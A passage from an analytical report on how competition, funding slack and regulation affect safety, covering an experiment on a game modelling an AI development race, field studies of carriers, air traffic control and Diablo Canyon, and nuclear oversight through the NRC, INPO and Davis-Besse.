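Laboratory games test whether people respond to these incentives as the models assume. In earlier contest experiments, participants often took more risk when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the reward. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) designed a game specifically about safety in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival technology companies, and 340 people finished.

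In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. If both played Safe, each earned 1 unit of experimental money, and if both played Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner who had played Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, multiplied by the fraction of rounds the winner had played Unsafe.

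Excluding the first round, participants played Unsafe in 56 percent of rounds whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted safer play at 90 percent. In a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, the figure was 64 percent. Participants' general appetite for risk, which the researchers measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict how they played.

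The payoffs may explain part of this. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a player who also plays Safe for nine rounds ties and earns 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins outright and can expect about 99 units, even when the maximum risk is 90 percent. The game therefore rewarded a little corner-cutting in every group, regardless of players' attitudes to risk.

The paper's main conclusions come from unplanned analyses. In the fullest regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move. That could mean people copy their rivals, but two people who both like to play Unsafe will also look as if they are copying each other. In a different regression that accounts for each pair's general level of Unsafe play, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the effect just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

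The evidence for the paper's title claim, that falling behind makes people reckless, is weaker still. In the fullest regression, the effect is barely significant (*p* = 0.048) among players who had just played Safe against a rival who also played Safe. Among players who had just played Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those who were ahead more likely to play Unsafe again.

The design also can't show how much competition contributes, because every participant had a rival and the same prize for beating that rival. Testing this would require another group that earned the same money for progress but had no rival. Participants also risked only their own bonus, so the game omits the harm to other people that makes a real company's decision a public concern. And a player with £2 at stake has no board, lawyers or regulator to answer to, and no engineers who might refuse.

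## Field studies: slack and money inside carriers, control rooms and power companies

Unlike the players in that experiment, the people the Berkeley researchers studied had colleagues to consult, equipment to maintain and budgets to defend. The researchers watched them at work, mostly on days when nothing went wrong. According to Roberts, formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use at first, because nobody knew enough about such organizations to write good questions. So the researchers stood in control rooms and on flight decks and asked people what they were doing.

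The researchers followed the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise* under four captains, from training off California across the Pacific to the South China Sea. *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement* (La Porte and Thomas, 1993) describes how the team at Diablo Canyon passed the plant's own training and tests so that they could enter secure areas without an escort. Over six months they spent more than 100 person-days there, at all hours. They interviewed more than 100 people, surveyed about half of the 1,100 employees, and sat in on the meetings that followed a malfunction.

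### A ship with no spare bunks

A carrier has nowhere for extra people to sleep, so its slack consists mostly of crew members who can do each other's jobs. While a plane is coming in, as many as a dozen people in different parts of the ship may be listening to the radio channel that carries the arresting-gear settings, and crews in two separate places repeat each setting aloud. Rochlin and colleagues noticed that experienced crew members hardly seemed to follow the words, but waited for something that did not fit and reacted to it almost at once. Most of them had another task at the time, so the extra check required little beyond attention and training.

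The researchers describe two ways of arranging such backups. One is to run each unit below its capacity, as on the ship's bridge, so that it can take over the work of a unit that fails. The other is to train people with other main jobs to form a shadow unit in an emergency. The center from which officers direct a battle has no duplicate room, but each task done there has a backup somewhere on the carrier or its escorts.

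Both arrangements depend on constant training. A typical lieutenant commander is mastering his present job while teaching his juniors and learning his next one. The crew learns most of this at sea, because the manuals cover single tasks but hardly cover how they fit together. Time at sea is therefore the ship's main form of slack, and Congress pays for it through the Navy's budget. Rochlin and colleagues concluded that the Navy can't operate carriers this safely below a minimum cost.

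The carrier that lost two weeks of training gives some idea of what happens when funding drops below that minimum. The crew passed its evaluation, but only after the referees adapted their procedures to the shortened schedule. Anyone who saw only the result would have thought the ship as ready as any other. Rochlin and colleagues also suspected that an overloaded exercise, which combined parts of two usually separate exercises, had contributed to the grounding of the *Enterprise* on Bishop Rock, off San Diego. They describe the Navy as a "can-do" organization that hates to admit it isn't ready, which makes it a poor judge of how far its budget can safely fall.

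(Spare capacity can also make a carrier more dangerous. The ship takes as many aircraft and spare parts as it can, so that breakdowns and losses in battle will not cripple it. This crowds the deck and makes every movement of a plane riskier.)

### Extra eyes in the radar room

Air traffic controllers work with much wider safety margins than carrier crews do. They keep planes at least five miles apart, few controllers leave the job, and their equipment seldom changes. La Porte and Consolini observed that when traffic builds up, controllers with lighter loads gather behind the colleague at the busy radar position, look at the same screen, and quietly point out planes that may get too close to each other. They only make suggestions, and the controller at the position stays in charge.

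This works only if there are more controllers in the building than the traffic requires at that moment. The extra controllers look idle on a staffing chart for most of the day. The FAA paid for them from its federal budget, which came largely from taxes on air travel. An airline that thought the service too expensive could not switch to a cheaper air traffic system with fewer controllers.

### Rival analyses at Diablo Canyon

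Diablo Canyon had 140 to 150 jobs devoted to checking and improving the quality of its work. About 125 of them were at the plant, where they made up more than a tenth of the workforce. La Porte and Thomas found that these people belonged to many small groups with different bosses. Some answered to the plant manager or his assistant, while others worked at the plant but reported to offices in San Francisco, 200 miles away. The groups competed to find mistakes that others had missed, because they could earn credit for doing so.

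The arrangement protected the conceptual slack that Schulman described at this plant. A manager who disliked one group's analysis could not easily suppress it, because another group with a different superior might reach the same conclusion. The plant also convened a review group from several departments about 130 times a year to find out why something had failed, and La Porte and Thomas found no rule for when such a group should stop looking.

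Schulman warned that managers with thin margins are tempted to hold performance constant with elaborate rules and fixed job descriptions. He thought reliability came from managing fluctuations in how people work together. But La Porte and Thomas counted more than 4,500 written procedures at the plant they studied, and the number was growing by about 10 percent a year. One senior engineer thought the plant was 80 percent of the way to having a procedure for everything. The two accounts can both be right because the staff distrusted their own rules. They assumed every procedure had a flaw and grew nervous when one seemed correct. La Porte and Thomas wondered whether this suspicion would survive the retirement of the people who had started the plant up.

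Money had rarely been an obstacle, and an engineer who found a more reliable method could usually get it paid for. Managers liked to tell a story, possibly invented, of a senior executive who saw the operators' shabby toilets and demanded the best in the industry. The traditional rules for utilities made such spending easy, because the state commission let PG&E charge customers for its costs and earn about 10 percent on the capital it invested. A new control system could therefore add to profit, which probably led to some wasteful spending.

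Cost recovery alone does not explain the slack, though. The researchers also studied one of PG&E's fossil-fuel plants, which had the same owner and state commission but far fewer groups of this kind. The company paid for slack where the hazard was greatest and where federal nuclear inspectors had offices on site.

Just before the fieldwork began, a new agreement with the state changed how PG&E was paid for Diablo Canyon. The company could recover an agreed amount of its past investment only if the plant ran at 58 percent of capacity or more, and it kept the revenue from anything above that. The plant was averaging about 90 percent. Each reactor brought in $2.4 million a day at full power, or about $100,000 an hour, which was roughly the annual cost of one quality job. All 140 to 150 jobs cost about as much as six days of lost output from one reactor, so they paid for themselves if they prevented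 one such stoppage a year.

This is a commercial reason to keep slack that does not depend on fear of a meltdown, but it covers only precautions that also prevent ordinary breakdowns. The same agreement also made each day of planned refueling expensive. While the researchers were there, the plant cut one reactor's refueling stop from about 90 days to about 70, which was worth some $40 million a year, and then finished the other reactor's in 58. La Porte and Thomas describe the effort behind this and report no harm from it, but six months was too short to tell whether the faster work caused any.

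### What budget cuts did to the controllers

La Porte and Consolini wrote in 1991 that these organizations had had abundant resources "until recently", so the group studied them near the end of that abundance. Later fieldwork covered some of the same organizations when resources were scarcer.

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist known for her study of the *Challenger* disaster, observed and interviewed air traffic controllers at four facilities in New England in 2000 and 2001. *Dead Reckoning* (2021) combines her observations with a history of the air traffic system. The controllers she studied keep track of their neighbors' traffic and help without being asked. She also shows how decisions made in Washington can affect controllers many years later. In 1981 President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 striking controllers, and the FAA rushed to hire replacements, who reached retirement age at about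 the same time, from the mid-2000s on. In 2006 the agency imposed a contract that cut pay for new recruits, and many veterans left as soon as they could. Those who stayed worked overtime while training the newcomers.

This kind of slack takes years to rebuild. A new controller has to learn a particular section of airspace with an experienced controller sitting alongside, so a shortage of experienced controllers also slows the training of their replacements.

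In April 2013, federal budget cuts led the FAA to put controllers on unpaid leave. Flights ran late across the country, and within a week Congress passed a bill to end the delays. The agency had also stopped hiring and closed its training academy, but passengers had no way to notice these measures, which lasted for most of the year.

According to Vaughan, air traffic control stayed very safe despite the shortages because controllers worked longer and improvised where new equipment did not fit the job. Her evidence shows that controllers bore the strain, but it can't show how much closer the system came to an accident, since planes that stay apart leave no record of how tired the controller was.

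### California's grid after the monopoly

Controllers lost slack but kept their monopoly, while California's electricity system lost both. The state legislature voted in 1996 to open the industry to competition, and in 1998 a new nonprofit, the California Independent System Operator, took over running the high-voltage grid from PG&E and two other utilities. The utilities sold many of their power plants. Previously, a PG&E dispatcher who was short of power could order another of the company's plants to start, and customers paid to keep that plant in reserve. The new operator owned no plants and had to find a willing seller.

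The change also weakened the grid's physical margins. *Maintain, Enhance, and Improve Reliability of California’s Electric System under Restructuring*, a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report, describes too little investment in a grid that had to carry a growing number of market transactions.

Paul Schulman and the policy analyst Emery Roe were in the operator's control room during the electricity crisis of 2001, and they followed the operator until 2006. Schulman, Roe and colleagues (2004) point out in *High Reliability and the Management of Critical Infrastructures* that both sides of the old debate would have predicted failure. Linking the utilities' grids made the system more complex and more tightly coupled, the conditions that Perrow said lead to accidents. The market also made supply erratic, and the Berkeley group had thought reliable organizations needed steady inputs.

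California's power mostly stayed on. In 2001 the operator ordered rolling blackouts on six days, for a total of no more than 30 hours. It cut between 300 and 1,000 megawatts at any moment, while the state was using 20,000 to 30,000 or more. The cuts totaled slightly more than 14,000 megawatt-hours, about what 10.5 million of the state's roughly 11.5 million households use in an hour. For comparison, La Porte and Thomas report that the average PG&E customer in the 1980s lost power for about three hours a year.

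Schulman and colleagues attribute this to operators changing their methods depending on how erratic the system was and how many options they had for balancing supply and demand.

| Mode | Conditions | What operators do |
|---|---|---|
| Just in case | Calm, many options | Rely on large reserves |
| Just in time | Erratic, many options | Put together the supply they need at the last minute |
| Just for now | Erratic, few options | Patch each problem and hope that the patch holds |
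| Just this way | Few options, so operators force the system to be calm | Declare an emergency and give orders, including orders to cut customers off |

A utility with spare plants can spend most of its time in the first mode, but the crisis pushed the new operator into the others. Schulman and colleagues also found that tight coupling, a danger in Perrow's theory, could help, because operators on a connected grid can meet a shortage in one place with power from another.

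Much of this work broke with the planned, rule-bound style of the old monopolies. In *Systems that Should Have Failed*, de Bruijne and van Eeten report that operators relied on experiments on the running system, informal deals made from the control room, more support staff, and a gradual loosening of reliability standards. They write that operators often got enough information and authority to fix a problem only at the last minute. De Bruijne argues that such industries have changed from high-reliability organizations into high-reliability networks, in which nobody controls the whole system.

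The slack had partly changed form, as the operator had fewer power plants in reserve and depended more on skilled people in the control room. It was also using up its remaining margin. De Bruijne and van Eeten found that the frequency and length of outages stayed within the range of earlier years, but overloads on high-voltage lines and rule violations showed that the system was running closer to failure. On the worst days, reserves fell to about 1.5 percent. At a load of 30,000 megawatts, that is 450 megawatts, less than half the output of one Diablo Canyon reactor. The loosened standards are also a warning, because Rasmussen's model predicts them in an organization drifting toward the limit of safe operation.

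The total hours of lost power also make it hard to see the difference between the old system and the new, because most household outages come from storms and faults on local lines, which have little to do with how well the high-voltage grid is run. An extra hour on top of three is a small change for the customer, but it may be a large increase in the outages that come from the part of the system restructuring affected.

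### Does California refute the case for insulation?

The study is the best field evidence against the claim that reliability needs protection from competition, but it is consistent with much of that claim. The organization that kept the power on was a nonprofit with no competitor, so nobody in its control room risked losing customers by being careful. The power companies around it did compete, and it handled the problems they caused.

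Reliability was also expensive. Operators found power at the last minute, and someone had to buy it at crisis prices. IEEE Spectrum's *Portrait of a Mature Grid Operator* recounts that the crisis drove large utilities into insolvency within weeks and led to the state's governor losing his job. It also suggests that inexperience mattered, since the operator was still new. The 2003 blackout of the northeastern United States began in the area of a grid operator that was still setting up, and two operators with long histories largely contained it.

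A grid can also fail in a controlled way, which many hazardous systems can't. In a rolling blackout, the operator cuts off some customers so that the whole grid does not collapse. In the book that Roberts introduces, Schulman and Roe distinguish events that must never happen, such as a release of radiation, from events that nobody can prevent entirely, such as power cuts, where the aim is to recover quickly. Last-minute improvisation is reasonable in a power cut but much less so at a reactor, where a failed fix may leave no time for another.

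De Bruijne and van Eeten studied one firm that did face direct competition, the Dutch mobile telephone operator KPN Mobile. Between 1996 and 2001 it had to cut costs drastically while its customers increased sevenfold and its services sixfold. Incidents that affected customers rose by only about half, and the share of calls that went through improved steadily. But phone customers notice a failed call at once and can leave, so competition rewards reliability there. The case therefore provides little evidence about precautions that customers never see.

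When Schulman and Roe returned to California's grid control room in 2004, they thought its reliability was in danger. Their book, *High Reliability Management*, presents control room operators as a neglected part of public security. The operators' skill had kept the system from collapsing in 2001, but a method that depends on skill is vulnerable to fatigue and resignations, as the air traffic system was.

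### The limits of watching

A single case from fieldwork can refute a sweeping claim. California, for example, is a counterexample to the claim that a grid without a single owner must fail. La Porte and Thomas said that Diablo Canyon was not representative of the roughly 110 reactors then in the United States. They presented it as a case that would be unexpected under theories in which regulated firms do the minimum.

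Fieldwork is much worse at showing how much slack matters. The Berkeley group chose organizations for their good records, and all of them were well funded, so it had no poorly funded one for comparison. Money may have made these organizations reliable, but a good record may also have made money easier to get, or the public's fear of an accident may have led to both.

The researchers could also see only what their hosts let them see. Diablo Canyon gave them nearly complete freedom but suggested that they begin with its emergency exercise, when some 600 people knew that evaluators were watching. Rochlin and colleagues published their carrier findings in a Navy journal, thanked the Navy as their host, and concluded that carriers needed enough money for time at sea. They may well have been right, but an organization is likely to welcome researchers who conclude that it needs adequate funding.

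Visitors may not be able to see some of what keeps an organization reliable. Soule, in *HRO 15a Beyond Weick and Sutcliffe*, draws on decades of experience as a practitioner, including in carrier propulsion plants and nuclear maintenance, which the well-known studies of flight decks left out. He thinks the famous habits of reliable organizations rest on technical training and assumptions that are hard to grasp by observation alone. If so, visitors would tend to overrate dramatic acts, such as a sailor stopping a landing, and underrate years of inspection and qualification below decks.

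The carrier with the shortened training came closest to an experiment, because the Navy removed some slack and left most other things as they were. But the researchers studied only one ship, had no count of errors, and knew that training had been cut by two weeks when they judged that the risk had gone up.

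## Case studies of regulators and operators in nuclear power and air traffic control

The federal inspectors at Diablo Canyon worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors and can shut them down or fine their owners. Congress created it in the 1970s by splitting up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The new agency was independent of the industry, but its inspectors still knew much less about each plant than the people who ran it.

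### Two inspectors and two thousand workers

Every American nuclear plant has resident inspectors, who work on site and can see its operating data. At the time of the Diablo Canyon study, a plant usually had two or three, and teams of up to 20 specialists also visited each year. Most industries got far less attention. According to La Porte and Thomas, a federal workplace safety inspector had to cover 1,500 sites or more. But Diablo Canyon still had only two residents for a site where up to 2,000 people worked at busy times.

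The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires plants to report their own failures. Marcus (1988), in *Implementing Externally Induced Innovations*, writes that American plants had roughly 90 unsafe events in 1970 but over 3,000 a year by the late 1970s. Collecting reports did not ensure that anybody learned from them. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water but realized their mistake in time. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, where the operators had received no clear warning about the Ohio incident. They made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

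At Diablo Canyon, the NRC's senior resident inspector insisted that the plant report its problems before inspectors found them, and the NRC punished the plant much more heavily when it failed to do so. In one case the plant had to pay a substantial fine and recheck all its engineering drawings because of a small error in a drawing filed seven years earlier. A radiation protection manager greeted visiting inspectors with a list of his four or five most serious problems and asked them to tell him if his solutions weren't working.

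A rough calculation shows why plants had a financial reason to report problems. Suppose that reporting a problem costs a plant $50,000 in analysis, and that inspectors have a 1 in 10 chance of finding it if the plant hides it. Reporting saves money only if discovery would cost the plant more than $500,000. A fine might not be that large, but a resident inspector who had lost confidence in the plant could delay its restart, and each reactor earned $2.4 million a day. If discovery would cost five days of output, or $12 million, reporting saves money even when the chance of discovery is only 1 in 200. The plant's competing quality groups also made discovery more likely, because no group could be sure that the others would keep quiet.

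Residents rarely had to use this power. When one hinted that some change would make him more comfortable, managers usually made it, even if they thought it unnecessary. They resisted changes they believed would make the plant less safe, but very rarely resisted because of cost, which was usually small compared with a day's lost output.

La Porte and Thomas were surprised that the plant set itself stricter rules than the NRC required. They proposed that how a company responds to regulation depends on how strong its regulator is and what the company thinks of the rules.

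| | Weak regulator | Strong regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Company thinks the rules are too strict | Evades them or wins the regulator over | Resists |
| Company shares the regulator's aims or thinks it can do better | Complies willingly | Adds stricter rules of its own |

The fieldwork supports only the last cell, since the researchers studied one plant with a strong regulator. They also conceded that the plant's extra effort might simply be a way to avoid costlier violations. Staff grudgingly said that the inspectors kept them on their toes and got them to do things they might not do otherwise. This suggests that even a plant proud of its own standards depended on the NRC to some extent.

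### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The utilities also began to inspect one another. *Hostages of each other*, by Joseph Rees, draws on more than a hundred interviews to explain how this happened. The title refers to the utilities' position after Three Mile Island, when each one's future depended on how the others ran their reactors. In December 1979, nine months after the accident, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They also hoped to escape stricter regulation by the NRC, according to the consultancy Stoneturn (2011), which relied on Rees's book for much of its account of INPO.

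By 2010 INPO was inspecting each plant every two years, with a team of about 20. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that inspection only. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they watched crews work and tested operators on a simulator. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so its inspectors usually knew as much as the people they inspected.

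INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities in a private room and read out every grade. About 40 percent of plants received a 1, and 10 to 15 percent received a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. A 5 meant the plant had to shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated the owners of the top plants in front of everyone.

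The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants and lost output, also charged lower premiums to plants with better grades. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from elsewhere, and it might have lost its coverage.

This pressure arose from unusual conditions. A chief executive had a selfish reason to worry about the worst plant in the country, because an accident there could close his own. In the 1980s most utilities were regional monopolies, so a company could lend its best engineers to a struggling neighbor without losing customers. The industry had only a few dozen companies, which used similar reactors, so inspectors could compare plants fairly. The person who heard a bad grade could change the plant's budget or replace its managers. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010)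 quotes an executive named Morris, who explained the industry's cooperation by saying "we sink or swim together".

Utilities also knew that the NRC could close a plant if peer pressure failed. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, including workers asleep on the job. INPO sent letters, scheduled more inspections and met with the company's officials, but the plant did not improve enough, and in 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for reopening it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

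Peach Bottom made INPO feared, but INPO had tried to persuade the company for more than two years before the NRC acted. In 2010 INPO's leaders told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill how self-regulation had improved safety at nuclear plants, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The commission then urged oil companies to set up a similar body to supplement government oversight, not replace it.

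INPO kept its grades secret so that plant staff would talk freely to its inspectors. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader spent nine years in court trying to obtain its reports and lost in 1993. In the mid-1980s the industry's own review recommended naming the best and worst plants, and Stoneturn reports that this was the only recommendation the industry rejected. NRC staff could still read INPO's assessments, and INPO alerted the agency to serious problems at particular plants.

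Secrecy may have made it easier to give harsh grades, but it also prevented outsiders from checking them. The industry's overall record did improve. By about 2010 an American reactor had an unplanned emergency shutdown roughly once every three years, compared with several a year in the early 1980s. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from INPO, because the NRC also added many new rules after 1979, operators gained experience, and each shutdown was expensive.

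### Did freedom make plants safer?

The NRC also had to decide how closely to prescribe what plants should do. After Three Mile Island it required newly licensed plants to have five full-time engineers who would study accidents and near misses at their own plant and others. The engineers worked at the plant but reported to somebody elsewhere who was not responsible for producing power. Marcus, a management scholar, and his team interviewed safety staff at 13 plants in 1982. He classed five plants as rule-bound, because they copied the NRC's model or did little more than the agency expected. He called the other eight autonomous, because they adapted the model or set up something similar before they had to. (The text of the paper mentions nine autonomous plants, but its tables show eight.)

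| Average per plant | Rule-bound | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe events reported, 1981 | 92.6 | 49.4 |
| Unsafe events reported, 1982 | 109.2 | 45.3 |
| Events due to human error, 1982 | 34.0 | 11.1 |
| Output as a share of capacity, 1982 | 59.1% | 61.7% |

The interviews suggest that the difference came from how plant staff treated the engineers. At two plants that copied the NRC's model exactly, the engineers worked in a temporary building in the parking lot and needed visitors' badges to enter the plant. One manager pointed to a huge stack of their recommendations and said he had acted on about a quarter of an inch of it. Two other plants had voluntarily set up groups with almost the same structure, but plant staff there respected the engineers and promptly carried out their advice.

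The rule-bound plants already had nearly twice as many unsafe events in 1981, before most of the new groups could have had much effect. The number of events in 1981 alone correctly predicted how 85 percent of the plants would respond. Marcus sees two self-perpetuating cycles. In one, regulators watch a plant with a bad record more closely, so its managers follow the rules to the letter and their staff take less responsibility. In the other, managers with a good record have more freedom and make better use of it.

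The numbers fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that well-run plants had good records and handled the new requirement well. From 1981 to 1982, events rose by about 17 per plant in the rule-bound group and fell by about 4 in the other, but both changes are too small compared with the differences between plants in the same group to show which explanation is right. The large gap in human error does not show this either, because the NRC had changed its definitions and Marcus had no comparable figures for 1981.

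The autonomous plants belonged to more profitable utilities, which could also explain part of the difference. Marcus's results held when he controlled for profits, age, size and debt, but 13 plants are too few to separate so many influences. The number of reports also depends on how willing a plant is to report.

Marcus suggests that poorly performing plants would probably improve with more autonomy. This is his least certain conclusion, because regulators rarely gave such plants much freedom, so he had almost no examples to examine. His interviews better support the more modest conclusion that a plant can comply fully with a rule and gain almost nothing from it.

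The NRC had trouble turning such findings into rules. Wellock (2021), in *Social Scientists in an Adversarial Environment*, writes that perhaps no other nuclear regulator has been as supportive of research on organization and safety as the NRC, or as cautious about applying it. Some caution was reasonable, because an inspector can measure a leak more easily than a manager's attitude toward advice.

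### Confession without punishment in aviation

A nuclear plant's instruments record many of its failures, but in aviation often only the pilot knows about a mistake. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

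The FAA responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. So in 1976 NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the FAA, which pays for it. NASA's analysts, many of them former pilots and controllers, read each report, call the writer if they need more information, and then remove the names. They pass warnings to the FAA and the industry.

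The FAA also promises not to fine or suspend a person who sends NASA a report within ten days of an unintentional violation. It can still record the violation, and the promise excludes accidents, crimes and people with a recent violation. Pilots therefore have a reason to report quickly, and NASA has no power to punish them. At Diablo Canyon, by contrast, the threat of a harsher penalty encouraged disclosure.

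The system has collected some two million reports. Investigators can learn from them how people make mistakes, but not how often, because nobody knows how many mistakes go unreported. The FAA had the same difficulty measuring errors by its own controllers. Recorded errors rose from 1,234 in 2009 to 1,887 in 2010, after the agency introduced a confidential reporting program for controllers. The FAA attributed much of the increase to better reporting, but government auditors doubted that this was the whole explanation.

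The FAA both runs air traffic control and regulates its safety, which is unusual. Since 2005 a separate office within the agency has overseen the controllers, but its head and the head of air traffic control answer to the same administrator. This arrangement makes it easier to share information and expertise, but it also weakens the threat of enforcement, because the FAA cannot close its own air traffic system the way the NRC can close a reactor while other plants supply the electricity.

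(The FAA also relies on the companies it regulates, since it lets Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing's designs on its behalf.)

A collision in January 2025 exposed the weakness of having the FAA both run and regulate air traffic control. An Army helicopter flying a route along the Potomac River hit an airliner about to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, including 85 times within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA already had the data but had not moved the route. An independent regulator might also have missed the pattern, but it would have had less reason to accept a route that helped keep traffic moving.

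### Davis-Besse

A separate regulator can also become too concerned about an operator's costs. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how enforcement at nuclear plants became stricter after 1979 and how congressional Republicans attacked it in the 1990s. Even before those attacks, the NRC was not always strict. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Disaster by Design/ Safety by Intent #53*, congressional auditors found after a 1996 scandal at the Millstone plant in Connecticut that the agency had let safety problems continue until margins shrank.

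In 2001 inspectors found cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. The NRC asked the plants most at risk of similar cracks to inspect their lids by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned one of those plants, Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant shut down for refueling at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant but did not issue it, and instead agreed that it could run until February 16.

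In March workers found a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's lid. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a crack, and the acid had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water. If the lining had burst, the plant would have lost cooling water through the hole and had to rely on its emergency systems.

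Stoneturn reports that the NRC had put Davis-Besse in its top category just before the discovery. The NRC's Inspector General found that concern about the cost of a shutdown seemed to have influenced staff. They had to weigh a certain loss for the company against a danger they could not see, as a manager does when deciding whether to cut a second maintenance team.

The delay added only about seven weeks to damage that had been growing for years, so an inspection in December would have found nearly the same hole. The resident inspectors, the plant's quality staff and INPO's visiting teams had all missed the damage during those years. FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC about earlier inspections of the lid, and its nuclear subsidiary agreed in 2006 to pay $28 million to settle a criminal case. The reporting system that worked at Diablo Canyon depends on managers believing that concealment will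 have worse consequences for them than disclosure, and some managers at Davis-Besse evidently did not believe this.

Stoneturn also describes a dispute about the NRC's ratings. Nuclear companies said that 99 percent of inspections ended with the best rating, green, because the plants were safe. Critics thought the measures could no longer distinguish good plants from bad ones. One person told Stoneturn that resident inspectors had to choose between becoming cozy with their plants and being ostracized, and that the NRC should rotate them more often. Stoneturn could not verify the claim, but the daily contact that lets residents learn how a plant works does create this risk.

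### Changes at the NRC since 2025

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the NRC to approve reactors faster, as part of a plan to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. The agency must decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and on applications to keep existing ones running within a year. It must also reorganize, cut staff in some areas, reconsider its radiation limits, and reduce an independent committee of safety experts to the minimum the law requires. The order also requires a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations, with final rules due in November 2026.

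The case for the order is that the NRC had become too cautious. Only two of the reactors it has authorized since 1978 have entered commercial operation. Congress had already told the agency in 2024 to make its licensing more efficient. Marcus's interviews also give some support for having fewer detailed rules, since a plant can follow a rule without becoming safer.

Other changes reduced the agency's independence. A February 2025 order required independent agencies to submit important regulations to the White House for review. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners, without giving a cause. Another order signed in May directed the Energy Department to authorize some test reactors without an NRC license. For those reactors, one department again both promotes and regulates nuclear power, jobs that Congress had separated in the 1970s.

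The May order left resident inspectors and event reports in place but told the NRC to revise its inspection program to reduce "unnecessary burdens". The effect on safety will depend heavily on whether residents can still delay a restart without fearing for their jobs. If they can't, then under La Porte and Thomas's scheme, companies like the one they studied will keep following the rules but stop exceeding them. Accident counts would not reveal such a change for years. Earlier signs would be plants reporting fewer problems before inspectors find them and shrinking their quality departments.

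## Public watchers: evidence on local opponents, oversight committees and publicity

People outside the regulator can also notice when a plant starts doing less for safety, if they can see what happens inside it. Neighbors of a nuclear plant can't walk in and count its quality inspectors, so what they can learn depends on the rights that a law or legal settlement gives them.

In the United States, the most important of these is the right to ask for a hearing when the NRC issues or changes a reactor license. People whose interests are at stake can submit specific objections, called contentions, and judges from the NRC's Atomic Safety and Licensing Board decide which ones deserve a hearing. A group that succeeds becomes an intervenor, a party to the case that can demand documents, cross-examine the company's witnesses and appeal to a federal court. Anyone can read most of the filings, including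 many inspection reports, and request other federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. California went further at Diablo Canyon by setting up a committee of experts who may enter the plant.

### Fifty years of objections at Diablo Canyon

The local group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace formed in 1969 to oppose the Vietnam War and has fought the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in legal proceedings since 1973. Its timeline, *Our History*, was written by committed opponents of nuclear power, but it records many more defeats than victories.

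The group's first big issue was earthquakes. Geologists had found a fault just offshore in 1969, after the government had approved construction of the first reactor. The licensing board held a two-and-a-half-month hearing but refused to let two of the group's earthquake experts testify in person. In 1979 it ruled that the plant could withstand earthquakes. A local newspaper reported that the board had copied two-thirds of its decision almost word for word from PG&E's legal arguments.

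In September 1981, the month the NRC approved a license for low-power tests, a young engineer discovered that workers had built part of the first reactor from a reversed design. The NRC suspended the license, and by the end of 1982 reviewers had found nearly 200 errors. The opponents had been right to distrust the board's assurances, but they had not found this mistake. It came to light only when somebody compared the design with the blueprint.

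Mothers for Peace had their clearest success in the 1990s. PG&E wanted to extend its licenses to make up for the years it had spent building the reactors. According to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Prehearing Conference Order* (1993), this would add more than 13 years to one license and almost 15 to the other. Mothers for Peace submitted eleven contentions, and the board accepted two, one about maintenance and one about a faulty fire-retardant material. The group had no experts of its own, so Jill ZamEk, a member who was not a lawyer, argued the case entirely by cross-examining the other side's witnesses.

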